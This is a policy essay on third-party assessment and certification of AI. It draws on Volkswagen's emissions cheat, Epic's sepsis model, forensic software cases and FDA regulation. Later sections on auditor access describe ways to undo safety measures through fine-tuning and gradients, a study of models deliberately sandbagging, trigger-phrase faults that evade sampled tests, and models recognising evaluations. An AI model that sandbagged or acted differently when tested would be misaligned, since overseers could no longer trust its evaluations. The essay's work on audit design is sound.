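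The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company could respond to a complaint by pointing to its certificate, even if the assessor never looked at the harm in question. The center's example is New York City's bias audit for hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The center still expects outside assessors to have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviewers and to bring a wider range of expertise.

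In September 2026, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked President Trump to publish the framework the federal government uses to review advanced AI models (ARI, 2026). The signatories include groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. They argue that nobody can hold the reviewers to account without knowing their standards, that smaller and open-source developers lose out if only the largest companies have seen the framework, and that Congress needs the framework to write good law. They accept that the government may have to withhold parts of it for confidentiality or national security. They ask for the assessor's rules, not any company's model or files, so most supporters of confidential assessment could sign the letter too.

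The two camps disagree more over whether to publish evidence about the products themselves. Advocates of disclosure say the public needs this evidence because outsiders find faults that certifiers miss.

### Faults that outsiders found by testing the product

Volkswagen's diesel cars had official approval in the US and Europe in 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University tested a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the study. Both Volkswagens met the US limits on rollers in a laboratory. The researchers then drove the cars on public roads with a portable exhaust analyser in each. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

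The researchers published these figures in May 2014 without knowing the cause. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company admitted the fraud in September 2015, after the agencies threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

Moritz Contag and colleagues explained the trick in *How They Did It* (2017). They obtained the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit, without the company's help. The firmware compared the distance travelled with the time since the engine started. The pollution controls worked fully as long as the two followed the same curve as in an official test. Once the car departed from that curve, the firmware let emissions rise. The researchers then wrote a program to search for such code, and it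 flagged a potential cheat in more than 400 of about 900 firmware versions.

The outsiders found the excess emissions by driving a car on the road with an analyser, and needed the code only to explain them. A certifier could have done the same. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but European regulators were slow to act, and road tests became part of EU approval only in 2017. Agencies with the power to keep Volkswagen's cars off the market made the company explain itself, which the American researchers could not have done.

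Hospitals could test a secret product in a similar way. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software used by many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The formula was proprietary, but hospitals had its scores and their own records of who later developed sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores with the records for 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

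Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so it was useful at some hospitals but may have been no better than guessing in at least one.

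The FDA had never reviewed Epic's model, so no certifier missed anything, though the model is often cited as a failure of regulation. The case shows that a developer's own figures can mislead. An assessor who had insisted on testing it at hospitals that supplied no training data might well have caught the problem before release.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside testing largely confirmed the company's results.

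But the same study shows that a general verdict on the model would be of little use to any one hospital. The researchers set the alert threshold in each health system so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which required a threshold of 14 out of 100 in one system and 37 in another. Between 74% and 87% of the patients the model then flagged did not have sepsis. These results may even overstate the model's performance, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore certain scores from the first hour, which excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test the model on its own patients.

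They also suggest why the first version did badly. One of its inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, so it may partly have been flagging people whose doctors already suspected an infection. The hospitals could measure the fault without knowing how the model worked, but they needed to know its inputs to explain it.

### Faults that took the code or the records

Road tests of vehicle emissions work because an analyser can measure what comes out of the exhaust pipe. But someone accused of drunk driving can't repeat the breath test, and nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in a stain from a crime scene. Defence lawyers have asked for the code that produced these results because they have no right answer to compare them with.

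The New Jersey Supreme Court had experts examine the source code of the Alcotest, a breath tester made by the German company Dräger. They found an error that could produce a wrong result when the device took a third breath sample. In 2008 the court accepted the machine as generally reliable but ordered a correction. Few tests would have triggered this fault, so code review was a good way to find it.

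In Massachusetts, defence experts studied the software of a later Alcotest. In 2017 a judge rejected their criticisms of it but found that the state laboratory had not calibrated the machines reliably. Lawyers then discovered that the laboratory had withheld records of hundreds of failed calibrations. In 2023 the state's highest court excluded almost eight years of results, which affected about 27,000 defendants. Publishing the calibration records would have exposed this failure, which could not be seen in the source code.

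New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate how likely it was that a mixture of DNA included a suspect's. A state commission approved it in 2010. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code. Adams found that the program discarded data in some circumstances, which the laboratory's published validation work had not described. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound. This is the clearest court case for advocates of disclosure, because an outsider found a step missing from the published description of a program that an official body had approved.

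Courts do not grant such access automatically. The maker of TrueAllele, a rival DNA program of about 170,000 lines, argued that published validation studies were enough to show it worked. A California appeals court refused a defendant access to the code in 2015, but a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the code in 2021.

Most of the judges who ordered access in the DNA cases let the defence's experts read the code under a duty of secrecy and did not order publication. (In New York, the judge later lifted that duty at the request of ProPublica, a news organisation, which published the code.) Access under secrecy resembles confidential assessment, except that the accused chose the expert. An expert working for the defence has a strong incentive to look for faults, and an ordinary certification scheme has nobody in that role. The cases therefore support a right for affected people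 to appoint their own assessor at least as much as they support public disclosure.

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* examined a program that Rotterdam used to pick out welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They obtained the model, its code and the data behind it, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the risk score changed. Berendt and colleagues cite the reporters' findings of bias against vulnerable groups as proof that internal checks are not enough. The case is fair evidence for that, but no outside certifier had approved the program, and the city's own audit office had criticised it before the journalists did. Their other example is weaker. They write that a court had "conditionally certified" that Workday's hiring software had an unequal effect on different groups, but the certification only allowed other applicants to join the lawsuit, and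 the court had not found that the software discriminated.

Outsiders thus needed the code mostly when they had no other way to establish the right answer. With the Volkswagens and the Epic model they had another way, so they could discover the fault from the product alone. Otherwise they needed code, data or internal records. Anyone can check a language model's arithmetic, but nobody can tell from a few conversations whether it would help a skilled attacker or whether its developer hid a bad test result. The model's source code would help little with either question, so the equivalents of the DNA program's code are the training data, the full test results and the developer's internal records.

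Outside testers also have less control over an AI model than over a car. The West Virginia researchers had the cars in their possession, but most users of a closed model reach it through the company's servers. The company can alter the model between two tests or close a tester's account. Berendt and colleagues compare this with social media, where platforms restricted researchers' access to data for years until the EU's Digital Services Act gave approved researchers a legal right to it. A similar right for AI models would let outsiders test without depending on the company's goodwill, and would not require the company to publish the weights.

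These cases also make outsiders look better than a fair comparison would. Researchers and defence lawyers publicise the faults they find, while a certifier that catches a fault before sale normally keeps it confidential, and the FDA doesn't normally publish the submissions it turns down. Outsiders clearly find some faults that certifiers miss, but we can't tell whether they find more than certifiers do as long as certifiers keep their findings secret. That is a reason to make certifiers publish some statistics.

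### What the public can learn about medical AI

Hospitals often cannot find out from the FDA's public summaries even roughly how a cleared product performs, and for whom, which suggests that certificates do not inform users well enough. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for basic facts about the tests in the summaries for 691 devices that entered the market up to July 2023, and often did not find them.

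| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Design of the study | 46.7% |
| Number of patients or samples | 53.3% |
| Whether researchers used old data or collected new data | 55.9% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Number of places where the tests took place | 81.6% |
| Any comparison of results between groups of patients | 91.3% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 95.5% |

The share of summaries that compare groups of patients rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. But over the same period the share of devices with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, though researchers have had less time to write about the newer devices.

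Even fewer devices have public evidence that they help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted every AI device authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered clinical trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, they found three trials of any kind.

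Their search relied heavily on trial numbers printed in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Their count of 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications is much lower than the 272 that Lin and colleagues found in a smaller set, apparently because it included only papers from those registered trials. The shortage of evidence on patients' health is still striking. Lin and colleagues used a different method and also found only three devices whose summaries reported patient outcomes.

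Makers don't reliably disclose key information about their AI products on their own. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products at between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products but gave the source of the training data for only five.

A fact missing from a public summary may still be in the confidential file, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove weak oversight. So although these studies are poor evidence about how well the FDA reviews devices, they are good evidence that a hospital often can't tell from the public record whether a product was tested on patients like its own. The hospital with many portable X-ray machines would not learn that a tool had missed a fifth of the collapsed lungs in portable scans. Trade secrecy hardly justifies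 omitting such facts, since a competitor can't copy a product from the number of patients in its trial.

### What AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much developers of general-purpose models tell the public. Its researchers, mostly from US universities, ask 100 yes-or-no questions on topics such as training data, energy use, risk tests and incident reports, and give a company one point for each adequate answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before.

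Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored far below IBM. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on six of them. Companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, although it remained one of the three highest scorers. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

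A high score means that a company answers questions, and it may have nothing to do with whether its models are safe. Some questions, such as how much water the company used for training, have no bearing on a model's behaviour. Test results are more relevant, and Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish them for their models' abilities and risks, but usually without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

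Downloadable models don't solve this problem, because anyone can run and test them, but outsiders must still take the company's word for what went into them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with a full account of the training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that publish weights, averaged only 30 points in the transparency index.

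### Readers, cheats and attackers

A disclosure can protect people who never read it, so it can be useful even if, as sceptics say, hardly anyone reads disclosures. Few Volkswagen drivers had heard of the West Virginia researchers, but that small team's published results were enough to prompt regulators to act. Still, even hospitals can be slow to act on published evidence. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

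But this kind of protection often comes late. Volkswagen had been selling its diesels in the United States since 2008, and New York's DNA laboratory had used its program for about five years before an outside expert read the code. An assessor can stop a product before it reaches anyone. Outsiders also need documents they can use. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, propose judging the summaries that the AI Act requires by whether they are clear, accurate and consistent, and whether they enable people to act. A copyright holder, for example, needs to learn from the summary whether contacting the company is worthwhile. A lenient regulator could accept a summary that is too vague for this purpose.

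The worry that companies will game published tests has better support, much of it from the Volkswagen case itself. The official test cycle was public, so the company's engineers could write software that recognised it. Road tests exposed the cheating because nobody could predict the route. The same problem arises when developers train language models on published test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator's test prompts stayed hidden from Google, the developer. Assessors who hide their questions can still publish what they test for, what counts as a pass, and the questions themselves once they are retired.

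Openness can also help people do harm. In July 2015, two months before Volkswagen confessed, the EPA opposed a proposed copyright exemption that would let people examine the software in their own vehicles. It feared that owners would alter their engines and pollute more. The concern was sensible, because some drivers do that, but the copyright restriction also discouraged researchers from looking for code like Volkswagen's. US copyright officials approved the exemption that October.

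For AI, this argument applies most strongly to weights, but advocates of disclosure mostly ask for other things. Only one of the transparency index's 100 questions is about whether the company has released its weights, and Writer is among the three highest scorers even though it keeps its flagship model's weights closed. A company could refuse to answer that question and those about how it guards against theft, and still publish its test methods, incidents and the origins of its data.

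## The case that general-purpose models cannot yet be certified

Some argue that an assessor would have nothing definite to certify in a general-purpose model, because nobody has yet settled what such a model is for or how well it must perform. Supporters of confidential assessment and advocates of public disclosure both assume instead that competent people could judge the model if they saw the right evidence. Publication wouldn't solve the problem, because even if a company released its weights, training data and every test result, the public would still have to decide which results matter and what score is good enough.

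The argument has four steps:

1. A certificate attests that a product is acceptable for an intended purpose.
2. The evidence is a test on a sample of that use, judged against a pass mark that somebody fixed beforehand.
3. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything they can put into words, so nobody can draw a representative sample of its uses or set one pass mark for all of them.
4. No test can therefore support a certificate that the model as a whole is safe.

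If this argument is right, tests can still show how well a model performs particular tasks, but the model in general cannot yet be certified. Most replies to the argument therefore propose certifying something else.

### One task and any task

The hypothetical X-ray tool had to answer one question about one kind of image, and experts knew the right answer for each test case. Its intended purpose made clear which patients and machines mattered, so an assessor worried about portable scanners could ask for more scans from them.

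Suppose instead that a company offers a chatbot that answers medical questions along with everything else. An assessor takes a month of medical conversations and has doctors mark the dangerous answers. Nine in ten questions concern everyday complaints, and 0.2% of the answers to them are dangerous. The rest concern doses of medicines, and 8% of the answers to those are dangerous. Overall, about 1% of answers are dangerous. Then a chain of clinics starts recommending the chatbot to patients with chronic illnesses, and questions about doses rise to half of all medical questions. The overall rate is now 4.1%, although the model has not changed.

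A change of hospital also affected the X-ray tool's results, but its developer could say which hospitals it was meant for. The chatbot's developer hasn't specified a mix of questions, so neither 1% nor 4.1% is the right figure for a certificate. The sample also leaves out conversations that only turn out to be medical later. For example, someone who asks for a week of fasting recipes may not mention that they take insulin.

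The pass mark is just as hard to set. A chatbot that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital will miss none of their heart attacks, but it will also send in many people who only have indigestion. Before an assessor can pass or fail it, somebody must decide how many needless visits are acceptable for each heart attack caught. A committee of cardiologists could do that for chest pain, but other committees would have to set comparable limits for headaches, tax advice and bridge repairs.

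### How the FDA has handled generative AI

Medical regulators met this problem early because US law relies on a product's intended use to decide whether it is a medical device and, if so, how strictly to regulate it. In November 2024, the FDA convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to discuss generative AI. The agency's briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), gives the example of an app for looking up whether a herb interacts with a drug. A conventional version reports what researchers have found, and the FDA generally does not enforce device rules against it because the risk is low. A generative version sold for the same purpose might also recommend a different herb or drug, which is treatment advice. Similarly, a program meant to summarise a visit to the doctor might insert a diagnosis that nobody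 had raised.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee recommended that developers describe a device's intended use in detail, including its specific uses, the setting and the role of any human supervisor (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2024). Members also wanted figures on how often the device makes things up and whether it gives the same answer twice. They recognised that a developer might struggle to provide this information if its device runs on another company's model.

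At the committee's November 2025 meeting on mental health, experts called for clearer lines between medical devices and wellness products, and between products people obtain for themselves and those a clinician prescribes and oversees, Mondaq reports. They also worried about chatbots that are not regulated as devices. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The article also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health.

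In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors. Some of this software is legally not a device if it meets certain conditions. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options as a device. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The exemption does not cover advice to patients.

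This exemption allows transparency to the user to replace an outside assessment, the reverse of what is usually proposed for AI. This works well when a program cites a guideline that the doctor can look up, but less well for a language model's general reasoning, because the model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of them was a generative AI device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, appears to contradict this. It reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product with a language-model function. The product follows up with patients between visits, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational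 interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA calls a device generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, so it may not count a product that uses a language model for conversation and conventional rules for medical decisions. On either account, the agency has not cleared an open-ended medical chatbot.

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to two other products, which draft reports on chest X-rays. This status gives developers closer contact with the agency but is not clearance. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes Cognita's program, and AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* describes Aidoc's. Both fall between the collapsed-lung tool and a chatbot because the input is always a chest X-ray, but the report can mention any finding, omit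 one or word it misleadingly. Aidoc's program leaves final approval to a radiologist.

The agency also runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data on real patients without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Examining software like a doctor

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a different way of testing generative AI devices. It conceded that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It also cited two studies that found generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules and proposed an approach closer to the way authorities license doctors.

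The licensing of doctors is the best counterexample to the four-step argument. Examiners don't test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet, yet most people accept the licence. The FDA's version would have two parts before release, according to Innolitics:

- Benchmarking would test the finished device on up to ten kinds of competence, depending on its purpose and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within its role when users try to lure it out, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for people with different accents.
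- Clinical confirmation would check the device in more realistic conditions. Developers might run it on old patient records, or run it alongside normal care with its answers hidden from staff, or have actors play patients. The riskiest devices might need a prospective clinical study.

The evidence required would increase with how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a hospital visit would need much more evidence than advice on a poison-ivy rash. Where there is no single correct answer, developers might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

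The comparison with doctors has limits. An examination works for people partly because someone who can explain one case of heart failure can usually recognise another. A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail when a patient phrases it differently, so the FDA proposes testing repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations. A licence also makes a doctor answerable, because the doctor can lose it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools.

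The standard for passing is also unsettled. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper does not discuss how developers should determine the design requirements from which they would derive acceptance criteria, and suggests addressing this before choosing tests. Some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

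None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says that the discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new powers. The comment period ended in October after hundreds of responses (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and published the main guidance years later.

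Even if the proposal succeeds, it would certify competence only in a defined medical role. Doctors are licensed to practise medicine, and no single licence also covers law and engineering.

### The "FDA for AI" debate

Some people have proposed that a government agency should approve the most advanced AI models before release, much as the FDA approves drugs. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call the FDA's method "approval regulation": the state requires a minimum of experiments and grants or refuses a licence at least partly on the results. They see four places where it fits advanced AI poorly:

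- The product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, while an AI model may reach users through many applications with different tools and safeguards.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.
- The risks can spread beyond the user. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient who takes it, but a model can help one person attack many others.
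- Several companies share the work of training, adapting and deploying a model, so it isn't obvious who should apply for the licence.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval in the future. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommends approval gates at which developers must prove that their foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) are safe enough to proceed. Regulators would examine the evidence directly, with help from outside evaluators, and would continue to do so along the whole supply chain. Industry fees would help pay for this. On this view, uncertainty about a new technology is a reason to require the company that wants to sell it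 to prove that it is safe.

The history of drug regulation gives the institute's position some support. In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The FDA's regulations did not specify what such a study must contain until 1970. An approval requirement can therefore come before agreement on methods, and can push companies to develop them. Without such a requirement, AI developers have less reason to pay for tests they might fail.

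But even in 1962 a drug company had to name the condition its drug was meant to treat. Carpenter and Ezell's point about the product is therefore the hardest to answer. An agency told to approve a general-purpose model would have to decide which of its uses to examine, and two honest reviewers could reach opposite verdicts by choosing different ones. Doctors can legally prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never approved, so drug approval allows some open-ended use. But a doctor decides in each case whether the drug suits the patient, and nobody does this for someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home.

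### Certifying the product built on the model

One reply is to leave the general-purpose model uncertified and assess each product built on it. The FDA and European lawmakers have chosen this approach for medical devices. Unlike the general-purpose model, each product has an intended purpose, which makes a representative test possible. For example, a company could build an assistant to help nurses check doses, block other topics, and test it on real dose queries.

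The assessor still needs some information about the underlying model that the product's developer often can't provide. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "master files", in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential details of the model's architecture, training data, known medical failures and safeguards. A device company could refer to the file with the owner's permission, without having to see it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this resembles the way a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsules. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any device, so each device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

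This arrangement replaces disclosure between two companies with confidential access. It suits the purpose well, but model developers have little reason to take part. The FDA itself asks what would make the files useful given the "limited incentive to disclose".

Product certification also does not cover AI tools that are not sold as regulated products. Someone with chest pain can ask an ordinary chatbot what to do, but the FDA does not currently regulate such chatbots. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Dexcom, for example, added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and says it needed no premarket submission.

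According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA's discussion paper suggests that the agency will judge a product by what it does, not by its label. If so, a developer could not escape scrutiny by adding "talk to your doctor" to firm instructions. But Covington points out that the discussion paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices.

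Certifying individual products would also leave out dangers that come from the model itself. If fifty certified products run on the same model and it has a hidden fault, fifty assessors may each miss it because each tested only a narrow use. Certifying an AI nursing assistant does not address weapons misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will use a different product.

### Certifying against named hazards

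An assessor can evaluate a model that has no intended purpose if the standard specifies a harm to prevent. The standard might require, for instance, that a model give a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. The assessor then needs to test a sample of ways to cause that harm, and can ignore unrelated uses such as writing poetry.

Such a test is most convincing when the model lacks the ability. If skilled testers remove the safeguards, try hard and still get nothing useful, the wording of an attacker's request matters little. If the model does have the ability, the certificate depends on the safeguards, and attackers look for requests that the assessor didn't try.

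Suppose assessors make 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, the assessors can be 95% confident that this chance is below about 0.3%. But if it is really 0.1%, they had a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts of the same kind has a 63% chance of at least one. The certificate would therefore have to cover how quickly the company notices and blocks such an attacker, as well as the model's answers.

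A pass mark is easier to set for a specific harm than for a model in general, but somebody still has to decide how much help from the model counts as "significant" compared with a search engine or a textbook. A public authority could set that threshold for a few catastrophic harms.

A list of hazards covers only what its writers thought of. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. The hazard approach works well for weapons. But unintended behaviour includes every wrong answer that could hurt somebody, so testing for it would again require sampling all possible uses. The list could include failing to send a heart-attack patient to hospital, but naming every such error would require covering all of medicine.

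### Certifying the company

Assessors could also examine how a company builds and releases its models. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessing a model in isolation can lead to false conclusions, because risk also depends on the computers it runs on and the people who make decisions about it. An unreleased model can still cause harm if employees use it or someone steals it. The auditors they propose would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices.

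An auditor doesn't need a list of the model's uses to find out whether the company tested for misuse before release, whether managers overruled the safety staff, and who had access to the weights. The annual audits in Illinois will cover some of these questions.

Following prescribed procedures is evidence that a product is safe only if those procedures work. For medical devices, decades of recalls have shown which procedures matter, and regulators still ask for evidence about the device itself. AI companies have a much shorter record. An auditor could truthfully report that a company tested its chatbot's advice on chest pain as its policy required, even if the policy called for too few tests and set the pass mark too low.

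Brundage and colleagues believe that auditors cannot yet rule out significant deception by the company, because doing so would take an audit at the highest of their four levels, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A company's certificate also cannot cover what happens after the company publishes a model's weights, because its procedures don't bind the people who download the weights.

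## How much access an assessor needs

Assessors usually want to see more of a model than its developer wants to show. A developer reveals least when the assessor only sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer does. Assessors also ask for the weights, the training records and the results of the developer's own tests. The access they get limits what a certificate can mean, because they can't report faults they had no way to find.

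### Three kinds of access

Most of the debate uses distinctions from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the assessor can also see the weights and the model's internal activity, and can train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as the training data, methods, documentation, the developer's own test results and deployment details.

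To check that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a certain poison, a black-box assessor might ask for the recipe in several hundred ways and count the refusals. Some refusals may come from the model and others from a separate filter that blocks the question before it reaches the model. They look alike from outside, so the assessor can't tell how the model would respond if the filter failed.

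A white-box assessor can switch the filter off and then use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. It can calculate which changes make the model more likely to give the recipe, instead of guessing at wordings. It can also train the model briefly on a few harmful examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which such training almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If the recipe then appears, the model still contained that information despite its earlier refusals.

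A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an assessor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can turn up examples of this but can't show that there are none. Casper and colleagues argue that if a program trained to read the model's internal activity couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. They concede that such methods are imperfect.

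With outside-the-box access, the assessor could search the training data for the recipe and read which attacks had worked in the company's own tests. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to find by querying the finished models.

Black-box testers can do more than the paper's title suggests. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on a model with public weights and then trying them on the closed models. People who just write clever prompts have also been among the best attackers. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point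 about source code, which reveals little about a neural network, but the argument doesn't apply to weights or training data.

Later research supports letting assessors train the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied models that sandbagged, or deliberately performed below their ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability, while changing the prompts did not do so reliably. But training sometimes also improved honest models, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

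Assessors can also check for signs of cheating in the "chain of thought" that most leading models now write out before they answer. This evidence hardly existed when Casper and colleagues wrote. A chain of thought may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, but it often reveals more than the answer alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives chains of thought as an example of adequate access for outside evaluators, along with gradients, internal activity and the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

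### What a clean test run can show

No finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave unless the assessor makes further assumptions. An assessor who assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use can at least estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence. That rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the assessor can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

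A doctor who spent five minutes marking each of 30,000 medical answers would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Even then, a service that answers ten million medical questions a day could give up to 1,000 dangerous answers a day without contradicting the test result. Another AI model could mark the answers faster, but the assessor would then have to check that model's marking.

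The number of tests can also mislead. An assessor that asks each of 300 questions in 100 wordings has run 30,000 tests. But if the model tends to get all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, those tests give little more evidence than 300 would, and the limit is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model that misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears would pass if no test contained the phrase, just as Eddie Tipton's rigged lottery program would have passed tests run on ordinary days. White-box methods help because the assessor can search for failures directly instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample, but the search can still miss failures.

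### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold if the model can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

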